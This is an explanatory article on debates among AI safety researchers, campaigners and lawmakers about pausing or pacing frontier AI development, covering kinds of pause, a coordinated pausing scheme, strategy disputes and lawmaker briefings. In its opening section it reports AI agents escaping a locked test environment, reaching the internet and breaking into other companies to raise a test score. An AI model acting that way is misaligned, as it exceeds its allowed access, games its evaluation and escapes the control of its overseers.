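# Public dialogue between AI safety researchers and policymakers about pausing frontier AI development

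## What a pause would mean and who would have to discuss it

A pause on frontier AI development is a temporary halt to training or developing AI systems above a stated level. It ends on a set date or when a set condition is met. Since 2023, researchers who fear that people will lose control of advanced AI have asked governments for such a halt, or something close to it. People use "pause" for at least five different requests, and a legislator who rejects one may not object to another.

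Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. A handful of companies build them, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States. The term excludes most AI software. Newer models keep replacing older ones as the most capable, so a rule about "frontier AI" covers different models each year.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A small early example came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the agents were trying to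 score higher on a cybersecurity test. The damage was minimal. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that disregards its instructions in the same way could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He gives no calculation for this forecast.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. A weak form already exists, in which models write software and analyse experiments while people direct the work. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains that gains could compound much faster than they do now if models come to build their successors with very little human help. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its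 code. The company reported this itself, and writing code is only part of research, so the figure is weak evidence of how near the stronger form is.

### Five different requests

A fixed-length pause is the simplest of the five. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to step in if the companies refused. Such a pause ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has learned anything. Amodei makes roughly this objection. He thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but he now believes that an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

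One kind of pause would last until lawmakers pass rules for AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the newest example, a seven-figure campaign by a group called Irreplaceable to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, believes a halt would give Congress enough time to write good legislation. People in the industry also complain that politics moves too slowly for AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likened political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. But only a government can bind every company to a halt, so Congress would have to pass the halt quickly to gain time for the permanent rules. If it then deadlocked over those rules, the halt would have no obvious end.

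A triggered pause begins only when a model fails a safety test. The developer stops work on that model, other developers stop work on similar ones, and all of them resume once they have understood and dealt with the danger. This version should be easier to accept for people who doubt that current models are dangerous, because work continues unless a test fails.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, so a lack of evidence would be enough to hold a model back. They would measure capability largely by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points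 out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if they did not.

Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development without necessarily stopping it, and it has no end date. Training continues, but companies take longer over each step, and outside evaluators confirm that the safety work has kept up. Amodei's September plan has three parts: evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

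The distinction between pacing and pausing is less clear than its advocates suggest. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the legislation he outlines there would let the government block models it judged unsafe, and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Blocking an unsafe model would be a triggered pause, and the waiting period would be a short, fixed-length pause on a single use of the model.

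Other supporters of pacing ask for much less. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks so many people were able to sign because the statement calls for preparing to slow down rather than slowing down now. The signatories include doubters such as Danny Sawyer of Google, who signed because he would rather have a plan than panic, but who considers pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

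A superintelligence ban would forbid AI that exceeds human ability in most or all cognitive tasks, but work on weaker systems could go on at any speed. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would impose a permanent ban. Other proposals would lift the ban once stated conditions are met. Altman and Brockman want a still looser rule, which would limit how far AI may surpass people and raise that limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

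### The coordinated pausing scheme

*Coordinated pausing* (September 2023) sets out the most detailed early design for a triggered pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett wrote the paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and addressed it to frontier AI developers. The design has five steps.

1. Developers or outside evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people, finding security flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons.
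2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, cancels its release and does the same for similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already on the market and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure, from the company, from a public notice or through a third party such as an auditor. They then pause their own work on similar models.
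4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use. Ideally a third party oversees all this.
5. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting it higher than the threshold for failure, with harder and more varied tests.

Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that two large gaps remain. They do not define what counts as failing. The bar has to be high because a pause is so intrusive, but a bar set too high would let a dangerous model through. They also do not define how similar two models must be for one company's failure to stop another company's work, and a great deal of money would depend on that definition.

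Alaga and Schuett also describe four ways to make developers comply. The weakest is voluntary pausing, backed only by public pressure. Developers could instead sign a contract with penalties, though a rich company might simply pay the penalty and carry on. They could also all hire the same auditor, whose verdict on one model would bind everyone. Or a law could require testing and pausing, with a regulator deciding when work may resume. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor especially promising as a compromise between what would be good for society and what might happen in practice. Their main legal worry is antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors.

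The events of 2026 resemble the second step without the third. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, and Altman and Brockman complained afterwards that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. No rival had to stop in either case.

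### Who would have to talk to whom

Independent researchers at universities and nonprofits can speak freely, but they see little of what companies have not released. Campaign groups try to turn the researchers' worries into public demands, and their coalition now extends well beyond the AI safety community (the researchers, nonprofits, funders and forums concerned chiefly with catastrophic risks from AI). The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the Future of Life Institute and the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

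Company researchers know the newest models best, and their employers have the most to lose from a halt. But staff and management are not always at odds. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language of the employees' statement, so it does not seem to be a simple staff revolt.

On the government side, legislators write laws and hold hearings. Their staff do much of the reading and drafting, and often decide who gets a meeting. The executive branch (in the United States, the president and the federal departments) carries out the laws and negotiates with other countries. For example, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Under the bill, Congress would authorize the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident, according to Broadband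 Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In Britain and Canada, the two branches are less separate because ministers normally sit in Parliament.

Researchers need governments mostly because governments can bind every company at once. AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might be safer if all of them slowed down, but any company that slows alone falls behind. A government can change that by law. It can also remove the antitrust obstacle and open talks with China, neither of which a company or a nonprofit can do.

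In return, policymakers need technical knowledge in the form of a definition precise enough to put in a bill and a way to check whether companies comply. They also have to judge whose advice is disinterested. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei proposed a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, though he does not conclude that the danger is imaginary. His question is a reason for legislators to hear from people outside the industry as well.

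### Inside strategy, outside strategy and the Overton window

Advocates disagree about how to get companies and governments to listen. An inside strategy relies on jobs, advice and private relationships within those institutions. For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. An outside strategy relies on public pressure through letters, protests and campaigns such as Irreplaceable's. The employees' statement combines the two, since insiders used a public letter to make a cautious request.

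Much of the disagreement concerns the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme. People pursuing an inside strategy tend to treat the window as fixed for now and ask for something within it, since policymakers may stop meeting with advisers who sound extreme. People pursuing an outside strategy hope to move the window by asking for more than it currently allows, so that pacing looks moderate once enough people demand a ban.

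The two strategies can therefore interfere with each other. A campaigner's demands may embarrass an insider, and an insider who calls those demands unreasonable makes them harder to raise. Mowshowitz made the second complaint about an earlier Amodei essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accusing Amodei of "narrowing the window of potential actions" and of striking down people who speak too plainly. By September Amodei was himself calling for a slowdown, but he attributes his change of mind to faster AI progress and the Hugging Face break-in, so campaigners cannot simply take credit for it.

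### Timeline

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter asking for a pause of at least six months.
- **September 2023:** Alaga and Schuett publish the coordinated pausing scheme.
- **October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute publishes a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- **4 June 2026:** Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.
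- **21 July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 2026:** More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies sign *Pacing the Frontier*.
- **September 2026:** Amodei proposes pacing, and six technology chief executives sign a voluntary accord with President Trump.
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei outlines pacing legislation, and Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence.
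- **Early December 2026:** Irreplaceable campaigns for a halt to all frontier AI development.

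## Why AI safety researchers long avoided asking governments for a slowdown

Before 2023, most people who feared that AI might kill everyone worked on making it safe, and few asked anyone to stop building it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, listed the reasons she had heard for not asking and disputed most of them. Her first guess was that slowing AI was probably a good idea, and she objected that people around her had answered "of course not" and then stopped thinking about it.

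Nearly all the evidence about this reluctance comes from insiders describing what their friends and colleagues said, rather than from surveys. Grace admits that she is describing a large community from one person's perspective, and that people in Washington may have been having quite different conversations.

She used "slowing down" to mean more than a pause. It included cutting the general rate of progress (for example, through less funding), moving researchers from dangerous projects to safer ones, and halting some kinds of work until people could be confident of their safety. She also thought her colleagues applied a double standard, because they dismissed a slowdown as too hard after spending about fifteen years on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, which had looked extraordinarily hard too.

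### Why they held back

The most prominent reason was the fear of losing a race to less careful developers. The blogger Scott Alexander made this case in August 2022 in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt the companies that respond to shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less about safety, like Facebook, would take the lead. He asked whether his readers would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He made up the dates, but his argument depends on the delay being short. He conceded that a gap of thirty years could change the answer, because alignment research might advance enormously in that time.

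Regulation could in principle slow Facebook along with everyone else, but American rules do not bind China. Alexander told people working on AI policy that an agreement with China sounded really hard. They asked him whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

Safety researchers were also friendly with the AI companies, partly because of their shared history. People worried about AI safety helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of Anthropic's early money came from the same circles. The companies in turn employed safety teams, paid them well and let them study the newest models. Alexander expected a hostile campaign to put this relationship at risk. He also worried that students and academics, who generally like AI research, might come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*,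 a reply to Alexander, adds that the two groups held much the same philosophy, since both wanted a technological utopia and thought AI was the best tool for building it.

Some people thought delay was futile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Others told Grace that regulators would not understand advanced AI well enough to regulate it, or that nobody could convince enough people of the danger. A few thought fast progress was safer, because safety research might work best on models close to the dangerous ones.

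Grace also suspected that some people had less respectable motives, such as hoping that advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives, not wanting to sound like Luddites, or finding the work fascinating. She agreed with another writer that there was a "quasi-taboo" on the subject, perhaps because "slow down AI" made people think of sabotage or terrorism before they thought of lobbying. She added that the taboo itself still needed explaining. A taboo is hard to document because its main effect is that people say nothing.

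### How well Grace's replies hold up

Grace's reply to the concern about friendship is persuasive. Many AI researchers think the technology could be catastrophic, so asking for caution hardly betrays them. If the fear is that companies would retaliate, "fear of punishment" is a better term than "defection," which makes the cautious side sound guilty. Even if the AI safety community could not risk offending the companies, many people outside it could make the request.

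To the objection that a slowdown would be futile, she replied that even a year or two would be worth having. Safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can turn quickly, as it did in February 2020 when covid spread. She guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she had little evidence for this. The events of 2026 suggest she was too hopeful. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both came to favour slowing down, but this led to a couple of short, separate pauses that bound nobody else.

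She answered people who thought restraint was unheard of with a list of valuable technologies that societies had held back out of caution or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and strep A vaccines. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

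The list does show that economic value alone does not guarantee that a technology will be developed. Human genetic modification is probably her best case, because many countries have avoided it without an explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive. But a genetically modified child takes about twenty years to become a more productive adult, while a better AI model can earn money in the month it comes out. The list also includes nuclear weapons, which several countries built in large numbers while racing each other. The moratorium on recombinant DNA research (splicing genes from different organisms), which scientists adopted in 1974, ended quickly.

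*Is pausing AI possible?* has two closer comparisons, European opposition to genetically modified food and German opposition to nuclear power. In both cases the public beat a large industry, and a well-publicised event helped to turn opinion. A forum commenter pointed out, though, that governments could restrict modified crops cheaply because the crops were new, whereas fossil fuels were already used throughout the economy. AI resembled the crops much more in 2022 than it does now, so waiting has weakened Grace's comparison.

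### Whether it is really a race

Grace answers the race argument with game theory. Two players each decide whether to build. In the first version, an ordinary arms race, building uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In the second, if either player builds, everything is destroyed, so both lose ten units and anyone who built also loses the unit used to build. In the third, there is a 50% chance of destruction if either player builds. One player's expected results are as follows.

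| Choices | Arms race | Certain destruction | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You build, the other does not | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| The other builds, you do not | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, each player does best to build regardless of what the other does. If building is certain to cause destruction, neither player should ever build. If the chance of destruction is 50%, each does best to copy the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back.

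Whether a player should build depends on *p*, the probability of destruction. If the other player holds back, building is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is above zero only when *p* is below 45%. If the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so building is still the better choice unless *p* is above 90%.

These numbers are awkward for Grace. She cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction, and at that level her game is a plain arms race. She does warn that her numbers are invented and that extinction costs far more than ten times as much as building AI. If destruction costs 100 units, building alone stops paying at about 8%, which makes mutual restraint much more plausible. But the 90% figure stays where it is, because the player who holds back dies along with everyone else. So the game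 favours an agreement to stop and gives little support to stopping alone. (It also assumes that two builders are no more dangerous than one, which is generous to racing.)

Grace also built a more elaborate model, in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and you are certain to lose the race if you invest fully in safety. You should still put everything into safety, because half of your safety work benefits the rival, and a fairly safe victory by the rival is better than an unsafe one by you. The result would not hold if the rival ignored your research. But the example is enough to show that the case for racing is not obvious, which is all Grace claims.

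Alexander later made another objection to the race argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, where he asks who won the race for electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. The comparison holds if AI is about as important as electricity. Most people who fear losing control of AI expect it to matter far more, so the argument should be more persuasive to a legislator worried about lost business than to the researchers who had avoided asking for a slowdown.

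### Slowing AI under other names

Some readers thought Grace had exaggerated the gap. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where much of the AI safety community talks, said that her examples were too different to share a label and that people were already doing many of them. The examples included limiting access to computing power, persuading researchers to switch to safety work, agreeing on best practices, and restraining the release of models. The commenter preferred to reserve "slowing down AI" for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities, whether or not anyone uses the models, and agreed that there was little work on that.

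Another reader asked whether restraint in releasing models would also slow progress by reducing the money coming in. The commenter doubted it, saying that computing had become cheaper mostly for other reasons, such as demand for video games, and that Google was funding DeepMind as a long-term investment. The commenter thought companies could be much more careful without slowing down, but lacked good ideas and people to carry them out.

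The objection is partly right, and Grace had already conceded part of it when she wrote that people gave serious attention to versions of a slowdown under other names. But she found no one who was trying to slow AI now and saying so. This matters for a dialogue with governments because an official who hears about best practices and release policies cannot know that the adviser might prefer a halt.

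### Asking for less

After the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, it was harder to call the subject taboo. Many people who privately favoured stopping still argued for something milder in public. Later that year, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, set out the reasoning they kept hearing from them:

1. It would be great if progress toward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do) stopped, but that is not feasible.
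2. So I will argue for something feasible, even if it is not ideal.
3. If I state a belief or back a policy that sounds too extreme, people will take me less seriously on the feasible proposals.
4. So I will be tactical in what I say, while avoiding outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour call this lying. They argue that intentions do not excuse hiding a belief in a way that predictably leaves other people believing something false. They told the people who stay quiet, "YOU ARE the Overton window", and they think silence is also bad strategy, because it makes a halt look extreme and makes it harder for others to ask for one.

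Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They complained that safety advocates praised these policies loudly but kept quiet about their belief that in a saner world all progress toward more capable models would stop. When Leahy and Alfour argued for a halt, they repeatedly heard that they were a minority within their own community. They wanted prominent organisations, such as the funder Open Philanthropy, to say publicly that progress should stop and that there is otherwise more than a 10% chance that everyone dies.

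The best defence of moderation came in the comments under Leahy and Alfour's post. One commenter argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. Another, who had experience of animal advocacy, said that other social movements would have made no progress without compromise. A third asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or the companies actually held the view that Leahy and Alfour wanted them to announce. If they did not, Leahy and Alfour would be treating ordinary disagreement as secret dishonesty. Leahy and Alfour rely on private conversations, so an outsider cannot tell how often the people they spoke to were hiding their views rather than disagreeing.

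The minimum wage comparison shows that asking for a second-best policy is honest, but it answers only part of the charge. Everyone in a wage debate knows that campaigners would like more, while many legislators in 2023 had never heard of AI researchers who wanted to stop altogether. An adviser who recommended a responsible scaling policy to such a legislator, and said nothing else, would give the impression that experts thought further scaling was acceptable.

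Researchers can voice doubts about a pause campaign while making clear to policymakers that they think further scaling is dangerous. The post *We're Not Ready*, for example, accepts that training models even slightly bigger than the best existing ones adds to the risk, but warns that advocates who push for a pause now might get only a partial one. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. Or a government might ban large training runs while companies kept improving their algorithms and buying chips, which would make progress after the ban extraordinarily fast.

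### Whether asking for a pause backfires

Some people who wanted a pause thought that campaigning for one could do more harm than good. One worry was that warning governments about the dangers of AI would mainly convince them that it was powerful. Forum users pointed out that early warnings had persuaded some people not to build AI but persuaded others to build it first, which contributed to the founding of the leading companies. Governments that reacted the same way could do more damage than a start-up. One user who favoured a pause gave advocacy for it about a 50% chance of doing net good.

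PauseAI's founder replied that it was too late to keep AI's power secret, because ChatGPT had already shown it to everyone and billions of dollars were flowing in. The founder added that the idea that people could stop AI had yet to spread. The other side answered that governments could still give AI more attention than they did. A comment under Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* gives the founder some support. The commenter blames the AI safety community for creating the race, and reports that a Peking University professor had just urged China to go all-in to beat the United States. But the commenter attributes the rush of money to ChatGPT, which was a product release rather than a warning about AI.

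A second worry was that governments would adopt the wrong rules. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* gives the example of a government that hears only about the risks of bioweapons and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and regulates both. AI companies spend billions of dollars solving those two problems while building more capable models, until one of these models escapes control. The advocate then has to explain to officials that the real danger was something else. But the officials have already built institutions around the old rules, and they may feel deceived.

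This conflicts with Grace's view that even ignorant regulators can slow an industry, since clumsy rules do so every day, usually by accident. The disagreement depends on how valuable a delay would be. If a few extra years give researchers a real chance of solving alignment, a clumsy rule may help. The post assumes that a couple more years will not be enough, in which case a rule that satisfies politicians without preventing dangerous training could use up the only opportunity to pass a better one.

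One commenter replied that advocates can ask for modest rules and mention extinction in the same meeting. Another used invented figures to compare imperfect regulation with holding out for the perfect rule. This commenter assumed an 80% chance that AI improves gradually and gives visible warnings. Imperfect regulation would have a 50% chance of working in that case and none otherwise, while holding out would have a 5% chance in any case. Imperfect regulation would therefore be the better choice, with a 40% chance of working overall. Anyone who expects a sudden jump in capability would choose different figures. The post's author later added a note saying that the post no longer fully represented their views.

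The post recommends explaining the extinction risk to politicians plainly rather than staying silent, on the assumption that they can follow an argument. This is close to what Leahy and Alfour wanted.

*AI pause will likely backfire* raises a more basic objection, which is that a successful global pause is unlikely and that enforcing one would require a form of global government that could become a permanent tyranny. Better explanations to politicians would not remove that danger. Grace's partial answer is that countries often restrain a technology separately, for similar reasons, as they have with human cloning. This answer is weaker for AI, because one country that continued development might endanger the rest.

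### The dispute over PauseAI

By the middle of the decade, the argument had shifted to whether people who wanted a pause should support the campaign group PauseAI. A user of LessWrong, another forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that either everyone who thought slowing AI was a good idea should publicly support the group, or the idea was much more popular than the group and somebody should fix that.

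Many of the objections concerned the group's specific demands. On its website, the group proposed requiring government approval for any training run above a certain size, such as one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One critic pointed out that an individual could train a model that small. The group also wanted to ban models likely to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, unless their developers could guarantee their safety. Many models had already passed that mark without doing any harm. A defender thought the page was probably out of date and that the real aim was to keep existing AI and regulate anything stronger.

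Others disagreed about the policy itself. One commenter thought it would probably be bad for the United States to stop its own companies without slowing foreign ones, which matches the result of Grace's game. Another feared that a pause on private companies would leave secret military laboratories at the frontier within about three years. Someone replied that this would be wonderful, because small groups that could not share their results would progress much more slowly.

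Political capital was another concern. One commenter warned that opponents could use an advocate's support for a pause to argue against any milder proposal, and said the movement had been wiser to ask for basic reporting and transparency. Another user replied that calling a pause the best solution did little harm if advocates admitted it was not politically viable. This user thought the harm came from safety advocates dismissing a pause even in theory, which narrowed the Overton window.

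One PauseAI supporter wrote that machine learning research and long policy reports feel high-status, while public protests feel low-status and a bit silly. Strategy documents rarely give status as a reason. The admission comes from only one person, but it fits with the embarrassment that Grace described in 2022.

### What changed

MIRI changed course most sharply. For years it had worked on the theory of alignment and mostly ignored deep learning, the technique behind today's models. According to a supporter, it concluded in 2022 that its resources were better spent persuading the public to slow AI down. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that pausing was not enough and the world needed to shut AI development down altogether. By the end of 2024, MIRI was describing broad public communication as its strategy.

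MIRI's stated reasons for being candid are nearly the reverse of the four steps that Leahy and Alfour attacked. MIRI says that many people at other organisations agree with it in private but soften the message in public, so somebody needs to speak plainly. It thinks audiences are tired of political manoeuvring and notice when someone is managing them. It also thinks its request is so drastic that only the full argument could justify it. One LessWrong user doubted that MIRI was as candid as it claimed. The user argued that MIRI talks a great deal about preventing superintelligence but much less about what values a superintelligence should have, and that outsiders who notice the omission tend to imagine something sinister.

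In 2025 two LessWrong users asked why the site still paid so little attention to government and outreach. They cited MIRI's change of strategy and the campaign group ControlAI's surprising success in emailing British lawmakers. The first person to reply disputed the premise, having sorted a sample of the site's AI posts and found that 34% were clearly relevant to governance and another 12% were possibly relevant. One of the two users who had asked counted 12–15% from the same list, so the figure depended on what people meant by policy.

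Participants suggested that the site had long discouraged political argument, that technical people did not know how to change careers, and that there was little advanced training for them. One of the original posters accepted another explanation, that many of the most capable people had already moved into policy or outreach and no longer had much reason to post. If so, forum debates are a poor guide to what the community was doing by then, because they over-represent people who had not made that move.

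Alexander's view has changed considerably. In July 2026 he endorsed a joint slowdown by the United States and China in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which presents a scenario he helped write with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The plan centres on the agreement he had considered really hard to reach in 2022. He still dislikes holding back technology, which he calls historically one of the worst possible bets, and under the plan both countries would go as fast as they can without compromising on safety.

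*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even if AI systems end up doing most of the alignment research, the time they have before somebody builds the next generation still matters. This weakens the old hope that safety work could keep pace with the rest of AI development.

In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht fears that a drastic halt would restart the AI race on worse terms. Democracies currently lead in the infrastructure that AI needs, and he doesn't want to risk that lead. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a published exchange, discusses the worry that developers now know advanced AI is possible and would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ones designed to evade the pause's enforcers. This is a better argument than the old claim that delay is futile, because it describes how a pause could leave the world worse off. But it assumes that a quite different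 method exists and that people would find it before the pause had done any good.

The only direct counts of opinion in the community are small and informal. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* drew 39 votes on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of these, 13% wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, 26% wanted some form of pause now, and 21% wanted one after a particular event or threshold. Another 31% preferred other regulation, and 5% wanted to speed up. The 60% who favored a pause or a permanent ban were about two dozen self-selected respondents. A PauseAI volunteer also reported that most respondents to a survey of alignment researchers supported pausing so that their field could catch up.

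The LessWrong version, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, had about 30 voters, who leaned toward a global pause now or soon. They barely supported a unilateral pause and strongly opposed never building artificial general intelligence. They still thought it was fine to take a safety job at an AI company, including a less careful one.

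## Private briefings of lawmakers and their staff

Much of the reluctance to ask for a slowdown rested on guesses about how politicians would react. Two people who briefed lawmakers or their staff have published detailed accounts. Akash Wasil, then at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), had 50 to 70 meetings with US congressional staff in May and June 2023. He describes them under a pseudonym in Orpheus and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an interview on LessWrong. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers her briefings of more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 for ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence.

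Wasil and García Martínez are judging their own work, and both think it went well. Wasil was working on a licensing scheme for frontier AI, and García Martínez wanted targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. Neither was asking for a pause, so their accounts are better evidence of whether lawmakers will listen to a warning about extinction than of whether they would support a pause.

Before he went to Washington, Wasil consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Most told him such meetings seemed important and neglected but also confusing. Several encouraged him, and one fairly prominent person told him not to do it. The trip was his own idea, and CAIS allowed it.

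### Getting a meeting

Wasil began by sending a short mass email to staff who worked on technology policy. He mentioned CAIS and the comment he was drafting for a federal agency, which had asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable. The number of replies impressed him, and he doubted any other subject would have got him so many meetings.

García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she also wrote to others, offering a 45-minute briefing. More accepted than she had expected. If nobody answered, she kept writing, because she thinks a reply depends largely on being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her for persisting. At the end of a meeting, she tried to ask whether a colleague might be interested, and she asked for an introduction if she had trouble reaching that colleague.

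Private briefings in Washington are usually with aides. Wasil ranks the jobs in a typical office, from most to least influential, as chief of staff, legislative director, legislative assistant, legislative correspondent, and then interns and fellows. The ranking varies, since an intern whom the boss trusts on AI can have a lot of influence. Wasil mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, along with a few legislative directors, and staffers introduced him to two members of Congress.

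Outsiders can get these meetings too. PauseAI points out in its guide for volunteers that every US citizen can request meetings with at least three offices, those of their representative and two senators.

García Martínez usually met the lawmakers themselves, often with a colleague from ControlAI, and held only eight meetings with staff alone. Only about 25 of the 70 lawmakers were MPs in the House of Commons, which has 650 members and decides who governs. A similar number sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper house, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

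### What lawmakers and their staff knew

García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used ChatGPT or something similar for basic tasks, such as help with a speech. Few had anyone who could tell them more about it. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have two to four, and some peers (members of the Lords) have none.

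Wasil found much the same in Congress. Staffers had about 100 priorities each and had not had time to study AI, so they were glad to meet someone who would explain what a large language model is or how many companies build frontier AI. This probably explains much of the warm reception. A briefing teaches staffers, for free, about a subject their boss may soon ask about. It also gives the visitor a lot of influence, because an office without an AI specialist can't easily check what it is told.

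Technology companies can also meet lawmakers privately, and they do so more often than AI safety advocates. Several parliamentarians and staffers told García Martínez that companies often lobby them about AI's benefits, and that hearing about the risks was refreshing. The imbalance is probably worse among ministers. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* found at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry in official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1.

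The two evaluators acknowledge that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because ControlAI mostly approaches backbenchers (members without a government job) and meeting companies is part of a minister's work. They also declare a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft.

### What happens in the meeting

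Wasil would ask whether the staffer had questions or wanted him to start, and most wanted him to start. He introduced CAIS, explained that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined his regulatory ideas and paused for questions. Some staffers asked about extinction, while others asked about deepfakes or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China.

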